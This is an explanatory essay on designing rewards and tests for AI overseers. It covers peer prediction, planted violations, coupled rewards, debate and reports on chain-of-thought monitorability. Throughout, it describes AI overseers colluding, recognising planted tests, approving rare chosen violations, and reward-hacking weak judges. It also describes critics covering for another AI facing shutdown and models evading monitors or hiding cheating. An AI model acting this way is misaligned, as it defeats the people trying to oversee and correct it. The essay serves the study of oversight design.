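The obvious method, rewarding overseers when their reports match, can discourage them from reporting violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two overseers spots 40% of violations, independently of the other, and never raises a false alarm. Matching reports score 1 and differing reports score 0. An overseer that finds a violation can then expect to score 0.4 for reporting it and 0.6 for keeping quiet, because there is a 60% chance that the other overseer missed it. The two could also score 1 every time by approving everything without reading it.

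Peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys and similar tasks, pays for information instead of agreement. To score overseer A, the principal goes through three steps:

1. It works out how likely overseer B is to flag the work before anyone reports. Here that is 2%.
2. It updates this figure after reading A's report. If A flags the work, the figure rises to 40%. If A passes it, the figure falls to 1.2%.
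3. It looks at B's actual report and scores A by how much the update improved the prediction:

score = ln P(B's report given A's report) − ln P(B's report)

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 3.00 | −0.49 |
| A passes | −0.49 | 0.01 |

Agreeing on a flag now scores highly because flags are rare, while agreeing on a pass scores almost nothing because the principal already expected a pass. An overseer that has found a violation has an expected score of 0.90 if it reports it and −0.19 if it stays quiet. An overseer that has found nothing has an expected score of roughly zero if it says so and −0.45 if it raises a false alarm.

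### When only one overseer can see the fault

Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which paying overseers for agreement fails completely. The example is abstract, but it fits a software release that is equally likely to be sound or to contain one fault. If the release is sound, neither of the two overseers finds anything. If it has the fault, exactly one of them finds it. An overseer that has found nothing is type H, and one that has found the fault is type L. Both would rather approve the release whether or not it is sound, but the principal wants them to approve it only if it is.

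A type L overseer knows that the other is type H, so if the principal paid for agreement, it would claim to be type H too. A type H overseer thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other is also type H. The principal can use this difference in beliefs. It scores each report by the formula

2 × (probability that the reported type gives to the other's report) − (sum of the squares of the reported type's probabilities)

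which gives these scores:

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Report H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Report L | 1 | −1 |

A type H overseer expects a score of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 if it tells the truth and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 if it lies. A type L overseer expects 1 if it tells the truth and 7/9 if it lies. Both types therefore expect to score 2/9 more by telling the truth.

The principal also has to make the overseers act on their reports. It subtracts whatever an overseer gains from approving, and sets a reward of minus infinity for any action other than the one that follows from the reports. The overseers then make the right decision every time, whereas without these incentives they would approve every release and be right half the time.

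The principal needs to know what each type believes about the other overseer, and those beliefs have to differ between types. Suppose type H is actually 90% sure that the other overseer found nothing, but the principal still uses the scores above. Type H then expects a score of 0.71 for telling the truth and 0.80 for reporting a fault it never found. Lying has the higher expected score whenever type H's confidence is above five in six.

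Similar beliefs are also a problem because they weaken the incentive to be honest. If the two types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, honesty would be worth only 0.0002 more than lying, instead of 2/9 more, so the rewards would have to be over a thousand times larger to overcome the same temptation. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI systems need not cost money and have no upper limit. But larger rewards would also strengthen the incentive to lie if the principal was wrong about the types' beliefs.

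### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) get the probabilities from a language model, which they call an expert. The expert calculates how probable one participant's answer is, first by itself and then given another participant's answer to the same question. The increase in log probability is the score of the other participant's answer, so the expert doesn't have to judge who is right. The method adds up these scores over all pairs of participants and all experts.

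The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict others' mistakes, but someone who doesn't can't predict a better answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for large groups of participants and experts drawn from the same population.

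In the training experiment, the researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction to score answers from copies of the model, with SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth the size, as the expert. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having the 135M model, or even a model with 7 billion parameters, rate each answer directly.

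The study used its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, only to test whether stronger models get higher scores. On 37,079 questions, the 405-billion model generally scored above the 70-billion one, which scored above the 8-billion one. The main tests of deception used models of 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, with some copies told to be honest and others to deceive.

In those tests, peer prediction separated honest from deceptive copies better as the expert got smaller relative to the participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues explain the peer prediction result by comparing the expert to a juror. A witness's honesty matters much more to a weak juror, who depends on the witness, than to a capable one, who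 can work out the answer alone.

Factors other than size also matter. In a separate comparison of pairs of models, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 72% to 79% of questions when the participants had 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B did so on 74% to 77% of questions with participants of its own size, but for Qwen2.5-3B with one of the same participants, the figure was only 44%, which is worse than chance.

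Honest answers can also be wrong. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation between scores and correctness of 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, the best result in that test. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so their sign and order are more informative than their size. Peer prediction also worked much better in mathematics and science than elsewhere. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across subjects was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

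Given these results, peer prediction is most promising when the available judges are much weaker than the participants and the questions have definite answers. A developer with a judge that can assess the work has less reason to use peer prediction.

### Keeping verifiers honest when a few are not

Peer prediction doesn't remove the verifier's dilemma. In the opening example, honest checking earns an average of about 0.02 per piece of work, and passing everything unread loses 0.002. An overseer would therefore skip any check whose effort outweighed a gain of about 0.022. As violations become rarer, this margin shrinks and the reward for a shared flag grows without limit, so a small mistake about how common violations are can distort the scores.

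Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted faults, and replace the logarithmic score with a fixed table of rewards. They choose the table so that a verifier who checks honestly earns at least δ after the cost of checking, while one who lies or skips the check loses at least δ. The system compares each verifier with all the others and pays it the average reward.

This average limits the damage that dishonest verifiers can do. If there are n verifiers and no reward or penalty is larger than N, honest checking remains the best choice as long as the number of malicious or colluding verifiers is no more than:

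(δ / 2N) × (n − 1)

With 101 verifiers, a margin of 1 and a maximum reward of 10, the system can tolerate five dishonest verifiers, so the dishonest "minority" may have to be much smaller than 49%. The margin must also cover mistakes about what verifiers believe. If those mistakes use up half the margin, the guarantee holds for only half as many dishonest verifiers.

### Coupled rewards

Agents can also discipline each other through their actions. Bergemann and colleagues propose coupled rewards, in which each agent's reward depends on how far its action is from the other's.

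Suppose two agents buy euros for different branches of a company. Both know the right amount, which is the same for each branch, but one prefers to buy 300,000 too many and the other 150,000 too few. If the principal penalised both equally for disagreeing, they would move towards the midpoint and each buy about 75,000 too many, an error the principal could not detect by comparing their purchases.

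Suppose everyone knows that the second agent's bias is always half the first's and in the opposite direction, but the principal doesn't know the size of either. The principal can penalise the first agent roughly twice as heavily because its bias is larger. If the gap between their purchases is measured in millions, one suitable pair of penalties is 6.17 × gap² for the first agent and 2.83 × gap² for the second. The first then buys 22,500 too many and the second 22,500 too few.

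The remaining disagreement reveals both biases. In general:

gap between actions = η × difference between biases

where η is a number the principal chooses when it sets the penalties, here 0.1. The gap of 45,000 euros means that the biases are 450,000 apart. Since one is half the other with the opposite sign, they must be 300,000 and −150,000. The principal doesn't have to calculate this, because the penalties already correct for it. A smaller η brings both purchases closer to the right amount, but it also shrinks the gap, so small random errors matter more.

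The correction depends on the agents' biases lying on a known curve, where one rises as the other falls and both reach zero together. If both agents wanted to buy 300,000 too many, the principal would see them agree perfectly, as two unbiased agents would, and would make no correction. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on such a curve, and they leave open what the best design would be in that case.

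### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. The hope is that two AI systems arguing against each other will narrow their dispute to a point a judge can settle. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the two sides argue about a large code change until they disagree only about which version of a library is in use. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

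Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested a simple version at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve only about 67% of the problems, judged whether each final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

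At its best, the solver trained through debate got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% for one trained with the same judge but no critic and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. The critic helped more later in training, by keeping the judge accurate for much longer. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Slower training may explain some of this difference, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

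Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They expect debate training to produce this sort of manipulation by default. Wells and colleagues also got mixed results in a similar experiment in 2026. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

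### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

A debater can also win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to find that the number isn't prime, so one of the four claims must be false, but neither can work out which. The honest opponent has to guess, and the other side then divides the chosen range into four again. Over ten rounds, the chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in a million. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

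Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the opponent has to do. A "prover" breaks the question into smaller claims, and an "estimator" gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and labels its probability too high, too low or about right. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error and loses if it is wrong. The process repeats on the chosen claim until the last round, when a person judges a claim small enough to check directly.

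For the four ranges, the estimator can judge exactly one claim to be false and give each a 75% chance of being true, which is consistent with the number not being prime. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't identify a badly wrong estimate, and the estimator wins with these uncertain estimates without finding the false claim.

The guarantee has two parts. An honest prover can earn at least a certain reward against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. A dishonest prover earns less than that on average, even with an obfuscated argument, against an estimator that uses only moderately more computation. If these conditions nearly always hold, and training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator responds, the prover will answer almost all questions correctly. The result is about averages,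 so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate.

An argument is stable if small errors in the claims it rests on can't easily change its conclusion. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn this majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. The chance of that is at most 4ε, so ρ = 4. A long proof in which every step is essential is much less stable. The protocol may reject such an argument even when it is correct, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false arguments through.

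The estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can make only a few at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem with a new definition of stability. The paper contains no experiments with language models.

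### When agents coordinate

The two overseers in the opening example could agree to flag everything. If the principal kept using probabilities that assume honest reports, each would score 3.00 every time, compared with an average of 0.02 for honest work. If the principal noticed and updated its probabilities, A's flags would no longer help predict B's, and their scores would fall to zero. Qiu and colleagues' proof relies on experts that adjust in this way, but the experts in their experiments did not learn.

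The proof that honesty is an equilibrium also covers only one participant changing its behaviour at a time. When Qiu and colleagues put deceptive copies in a group of four, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored a single deceiver lower than the honest participants, but scored deceivers higher once they made up half the group. A 360-million-parameter expert still scored honest participants higher with two deceivers, and gave mixed results with three.

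Zhao and colleagues' limit covers colluding verifiers that each rely on their own observations. Verifiers that share their observations may still profit by giving the same report, although a small group of them doesn't spoil the incentives of the rest. With coupled rewards, the two buyers could do better by maximising their combined payoff, which would bring back the average error of 75,000 euros.

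Debate gives the agents less reason to coordinate because one side can gain reward only if the other loses it. This protects the principal only if the agents care about the reward. The critics that inflated grades to save another AI system from shutdown received no reward for doing so, and a debater with a similar motive could stay silent about a flaw. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy even when prompts told the model to behave badly, but overriding a prompt may be easier than overriding an aim the model learned in training.

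### When agents share a mistake

Peer prediction rewards agents for reporting what they believe, so it can reward a shared error. If both overseers mistake a harmless command for a violation, each scores 3.00 for flagging it. If one of them learns to recognise the command and correctly passes it while the other still flags it, the one that passes it scores −0.49.

The errors of real models often overlap, which also weakens the guarantee for verifiers, because Zhao and colleagues assume that each verifier's observation is independent of the others' given the true state of the work.

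In an ordinary debate, the judge never hears about a flaw that neither side notices. Prover-estimator debate has an advantage here because the estimator only has to give the flawed claim a suitably low probability, without finding the flaw. But an estimator that shares the prover's false confidence will give the claim too high a probability.

### When the final judge is wrong

Coupled rewards don't require a final judge, but they do require actions that the principal can measure on a scale. Peer prediction requires an expert that assigns sensible probabilities, even if it doesn't know the answers. The negative correlation with correctness for the 7-billion-parameter expert shows that a more capable expert can be a worse choice.

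Debate depends more directly on the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit it sooner, although letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. A human judge may be no safer, since people tend to move towards an answer they have already seen. Prover-estimator debate defines the correct answer as the one that human judgements on the smallest claims support. If people consistently misjudge those claims, both debaters can follow the rules and still reach a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

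Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers, so even a method designed to work without true answers needs a few to check that it works.

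## Testing an overseer with known violations

A principal can create cases with known answers by planting violations in the work an overseer checks. These cases show how often the overseer misses violations, and they also give it a reason to check if its reward depends on catching the planted ones.

### Rahman's contract

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2010) studies how to reward a monitor whose effort nobody can see. He begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and is too busy to count the money in the till, so she pays Bob to compare it with each night's bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same problem, and a fixed wage gives him no reason to count.

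Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Many organisations already test people in a similar way. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to the screens of airport baggage inspectors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays people for small online tasks, such as judging image quality, and mixes in some images whose quality is already known.

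In Rahman's formal version, the principal secretly tells a worker to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. The monitor doesn't hear the instruction and can discover what the worker did only by checking, which costs 1. The principal pays the monitor:

- 1/μ for reporting work when the instruction was to work
- 1/(1 − μ) for reporting shirking when the instruction was to shirk
- nothing for any other report

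A monitor that checks always earns the payment, which averages 2, leaving 1 after the cost of checking. A monitor that doesn't check also earns 1 on average, whichever report it makes, so slightly larger payments make checking the better choice.

If the principal plants a violation 3% of the time, the payment for reporting one is about 33. As planted violations become rarer, this payment grows without limit. The principal can make violations as rare as it likes, but it can't eliminate them, because the monitor would then have nothing to find.

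### Where the contract can fail

Rahman points out that the worker could reveal the instruction to the monitor, and both could then avoid any effort. An AI actor told to insert a fault could likewise leave a sign for the overseer. The principal can prevent this by having someone else insert the fault, but the fault may then look unlike the actor's own work.

A planted violation can also do damage. In Rahman's model, the principal loses the work the worker would have done. He suggests asking instead for a harmless but detectable action, such as changing the colour of one's socks. An AI developer can let the overseer judge a dangerous command and then block it even if the overseer approves.

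Real violations cause a further problem, because the contract assumes that the worker always follows instructions. Suppose Ann takes money on 3% of nights and a waiter steals on another 1%. When Bob finds a mismatch, there is a 75% chance that Ann caused it, so he is more likely to get his wage by reporting it. If the waiter instead steals on another 5% of nights, the chance falls to 37.5%, and Bob is more likely to get his wage by covering up the theft. A principal should therefore investigate an unexpected report before treating it as a false accusation.

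### A worked example

Suppose an actor never commits a violation, and the principal plants one in 3% of cases. Each check costs the overseer 1, correctly reporting a planted violation earns it 50, and a false accusation costs it 2. If an overseer that checks always reaches the right verdict, the average payoffs per case are:

| What the overseer does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every case | 0.03 × 50 − 1 | 0.50 |
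| Approves everything without checking | 0 | 0 |
| Accuses everything without checking | 0.03 × 50 − 0.97 × 2 | −0.44 |

Checking is the best choice even though the actor always behaves well. In the inspection game, that would have made checking pointless.

In general, checking is best when two conditions hold:

share planted × reward > cost of a check

(1 − share planted) × cost of a false accusation > cost of a check

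With these figures, the principal has to plant violations in more than 2% of cases, and the penalty for a false accusation has to be more than about 1.03. If the penalty were only 1, an overseer would earn 0.53 by making an accusation in every case, slightly more than it would earn by checking.

The principal can also require each accusation to identify the fault. An overseer that hasn't checked can't do this, so it would lose 2 on every case if it accused everything. The penalty for a false accusation could then be much smaller, which would make the overseer less reluctant to report something it was unsure about.

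The contract works less well for an overseer that often fails to recognise violations. If it finds only 60% of the planted violations when it checks, checking brings it 0.03 × 0.6 × 50 − 1 = −0.1, so it does better by approving everything. With these rewards, checking is worthwhile only if the overseer finds more than two thirds of the planted violations.

An overseer that can spot the planted cases at a glance can check only those and earn 0.03 × 49 = 1.47, almost three times as much as an overseer that checks everything. Training on planted violations can therefore teach a model to recognise tests rather than to check.

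### What a perfect test result establishes

Suppose an overseer reports all 300 violations that a developer plants. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have only a 4.9% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰). The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n planted violations and no misses, the upper limit is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Planted violations, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
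|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. That limit applies to the average across all the cases. If the test has 30 cases of each of ten kinds of violation, the miss rate for any one kind could be as high as 9.5%.

Choosing an overseer for its test score makes that score weaker evidence that the overseer is reliable. If a developer tests 20 overseers on 300 known violations, and each overseer misses 1% of violations on average, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The developer should test the chosen overseer again on new cases.

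These limits apply to real violations only if the planted ones resemble them. If a fifth of real violations are of a kind that nobody thought to plant, and the overseer misses all of those, it could catch every planted violation and still miss at least 20% of real ones. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code had a miss rate about three times as high on real violations as on artificial ones, although the two sets contained different kinds of violation. Testing it only on the artificial cases would have made it look too reliable. Testing an overseer on a fixed set of other systems' mistakes also tends not to reveal leniency towards its own work.

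The overseer must also be unable to tell planted cases from real ones. Suppose it recognises a share t of them and always reports those, but treats the rest as it treats real violations. Then:

upper limit on the real miss rate = upper limit from the test / (1 − t)

If the overseer recognises 90% of the planted violations as tests, catching all 300 shows only that it misses fewer than about 10% of real violations. If it recognises 99% as tests, it could get the same score and still miss every real violation.

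A disloyal overseer that lets through very few violations may escape detection even if it can't recognise tests. If it approves only one violation in 10,000, chosen for the damage it will do, a test with 300 planted violations has about a 3% chance of exposing it. Planting violations is a good way to measure an overseer's ordinary reliability but a poor way to rule out rare, deliberate failures.

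### Whether models recognise tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in May 2026 that frontier models are increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Jordan Taylor, the study's lead author, says this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which miclchen cites in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, similarly noted that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

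These statements concern AI systems in general and don't give a value for t. Planted violations may be harder for an overseer to recognise as tests than staged temptations are for an actor, because each planted case can be one item in a long stream of ordinary work. They may be easier to recognise if the same team writes them all in the same style.

You can't reliably find out whether an overseer recognised a test by asking it. AISI tested models for cheating, which means pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and all of them attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

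A developer can make planted violations harder for an overseer to recognize as tests by copying them from its incident logs, changing only a few details, and placing them among real cases. It can then ask another capable model to pick out the planted cases. If that model succeeds, the overseer probably could too. Failure is only moderately reassuring, because the overseer may notice something the other model missed.

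An overseer may still behave well if it merely suspects that a case could be a test. Rahman cites a study of police corruption in New York, where only a few officers secretly worked as informants, but the others couldn't be sure who would keep silent. Planted violations can likewise keep an overseer honest, but they don't show how it would behave if it were sure that nobody was testing it, and they stop deterring it once it can be sure.

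### Test material with known errors

A useful planted violation must be convincing, and its creator must know exactly what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets with known errors. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. They contain long solutions or arguments that experts either confirmed as correct or annotated with the errors they found. Some of the errors are genuine mistakes by AI models. Experts wrote others, and models inserted the rest on request, with experts reviewing the results.

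The researchers gave eight models two tasks. The models had to decide whether a solution was correct, and they had to identify the error if it was flawed. A Claude model judged whether their description matched the expert's. These are the best results for some of the datasets, with a score of 1 meaning perfect verdicts:

| Material | Score for verdicts (F1) | Errors identified | Errors identified in the comparison |
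|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34%, by one clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79%, by a model that also saw the correct solution |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | 91%, by a model that also saw the correct solution |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60%, by human experts |
| Arguments about code that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | Not measured | 40% | 26%, by human experts |

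An overseer could score well on verdicts and still explain them poorly. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the errors. A test that scores only approval or rejection can therefore make an overseer look more capable than it is. If an overseer rejects a faulty program because of a harmless line, the developer will change that line and leave the real fault in place.

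The last row of the table is the hardest case for both models and people. They often missed subtle errors in the reasoning when an argument reached the right conclusion. Some of the low score may come from disagreement about which error matters, since the experts' descriptions often didn't match each other either.

The leading models in the study, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, are more than a year old, and the best ones already matched or beat the researchers' human baselines on most of the datasets. The datasets are therefore more useful for testing whether a weak overseer can check a stronger model than for finding the limits of the newest overseers. Recchia and colleagues also warn that deceptive models may make different kinds of errors. A high score shows that an overseer can find faults like those in the datasets, but not that it would report them if it had a reason not to.

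### Testing whether an oversight method rewards honesty

Known answers can also test a whole method of oversight. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, run a method twice on the same question. An AI agent argues for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in the other. The researchers then compare how convincing the judge found each argument:

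agent score difference = ln(probability the judge gives the true answer when the agent argues for it) − ln(probability the judge gives the false answer when the agent argues for it)

If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is 0.29. The probabilities need not sum to 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means the method rewards honesty more than lying, and zero means it rewards both equally.

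Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to measuring how often the judge is right. A judge that accepted whatever the agent told it would have been right more than 90% of the time in their trials, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer that often. But the judge's agent score difference would be zero, because it would accept a lie just as readily.

Their experiment used 100 school-level mathematics problems with plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. To avoid infinite scores, the researchers reported a version of the measure that works out as twice the gap between the two probabilities, so the highest possible score is 2:

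| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Two agents debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| The judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one agent's argument | 1.23 |
| The judge questions one agent (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When the judge decides alone, the agent's score depends on whether it argues for what the judge already believes. Letting the judge read one argument worked no better than having it decide alone, and letting it question the agent worked far worse. Conversation seems to have given the lying agent more chances to persuade the judge. Similarly, in the experiments where people questioned a model, they moved towards its answer whether or not it was right.

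Debate did best, but its advantage over having the judge decide alone was small. More persuasive debaters were associated with higher scores, which suggests that debate could keep working as models improve. But the experiment used a single weak judge and easy problems. The agents also lied only because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie more skilfully.

The scores are also averages, so a method could score well by rewarding honesty on 99 questions and still reward a dangerous lie on the hundredth. Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also examining the worst results in later studies. For an AI overseer, that means reporting which kinds of planted violation it handled worst, alongside its overall miss rate.

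### How an overseer's view of the actor could get worse

A test result can become outdated even if the overseer stays the same, because newer AI systems may reveal less about what they are doing. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, examined this for AISI by reviewing the literature and interviewing 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They identify four things that an overseer can observe:

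| What the overseer observes | Why it helps | How it could become less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | They can reveal information that the model doesn't write down | Further training could change how the model represents concepts, so that existing tools no longer work |
| Chain of thought, the model's written reasoning | It can show a plan before the model acts on it | The model could do more of its reasoning in hidden internal states |
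| External actions | Some harmful actions are obvious from the action alone | Tasks could become too complex for the overseer to recognise harm, or the model could behave well only in tests |
| Communication between AI systems | Messages in ordinary text are readable | Systems could come to rely on memories stored as numbers instead of text |

The study describes more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It concludes that current methods largely work on today's systems, but that the properties they depend on are likely to erode unless developers act. Several kinds of degradation could happen together, and some could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the properties involved.

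These are forecasts based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about important parts of them, including whether models that reason in hidden internal states will replace models that reason in text. If they do, overseers will lose the source of evidence judged most informative in the study.

Experts disagreed about whether monitoring a system's actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. If so, developers could rely less on knowing a model's aims before deploying it. Others questioned whether models trained to support oversight, for example by being honest about their mistakes, would still do so outside training.

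Honeypots are staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and experts disagreed on whether a model's behaviour in them is meaningful evidence. A planted violation is a kind of honeypot for an overseer, so the same doubt applies. The doubt is stronger when the test is meant to show whether the overseer is loyal than when it is meant to measure whether the overseer can find a fault.

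In a personal comment on the study, Taylor calls current oversight "pretty decent". He thinks overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, but that researchers may be working under easy conditions now. The study recommends keeping some sources of evidence out of training so that developers can use them as an independent check. The same precaution applies to planted violations, because a developer who trains an overseer on all of them has none left to test what the overseer learned.

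### What developers publish about their own overseers

OpenAI has published evidence that one of its own forms of oversight is getting weaker. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) covers how well monitors can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as reporting a "substantial decrease" from previous models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, explains that the measure is how much incriminating information the model's reasoning contains when it misbehaves.

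OpenAI tested Astra both under ordinary conditions and while encouraging it to evade monitoring. The company concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions, and that it found no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary text.

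A miss rate describes an overseer paired with a particular actor, so a developer that changes the actor has to measure the rate again, even if the overseer stays the same. Better behaviour by the actor can make up for a weaker overseer, but only up to a point. If a new model commits half as many violations and the overseer misses twice the share of them, just as many get through. The evidence of better behaviour also comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

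OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome result, but outsiders have mostly responded to its findings rather than checked them. Astra uses looped Transformers, which let a model do more of its computation without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they feared other companies would take this design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

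Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development has a different weakness, because the company's own models made the ratings. Self-attribution bias may have skewed those ratings, so they need to be compared with people's judgements of the same work. Anthropic could also mix in examples that outside experts had already rated, and report how often its models agreed with the experts.

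The nearest outside review is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an earlier document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, questioned the report's use of survey answers because its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. It also argued that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The review covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so it can't validate the ratings in the September post.

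Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which concluded that the company's models were unable to scheme successfully. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument assumes, without demonstrating, that oversight of AI systems will be at least as effective as oversight of human employees. According to the review, oversight will probably be weaker in practice because people can't keep up with the growing volume of AI output, they come to trust the systems over time, and companies have a commercial reason to relax checks.

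It adds that AI systems may help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee them, which would give a misaligned system a way to weaken its own oversight. Planted violations could test part of this assumption if an outside evaluator chose the cases and published how many of them the company's overseers reported. The evaluator would need its own record of what it planted, since the company's logs might depend on software that the systems under test wrote.
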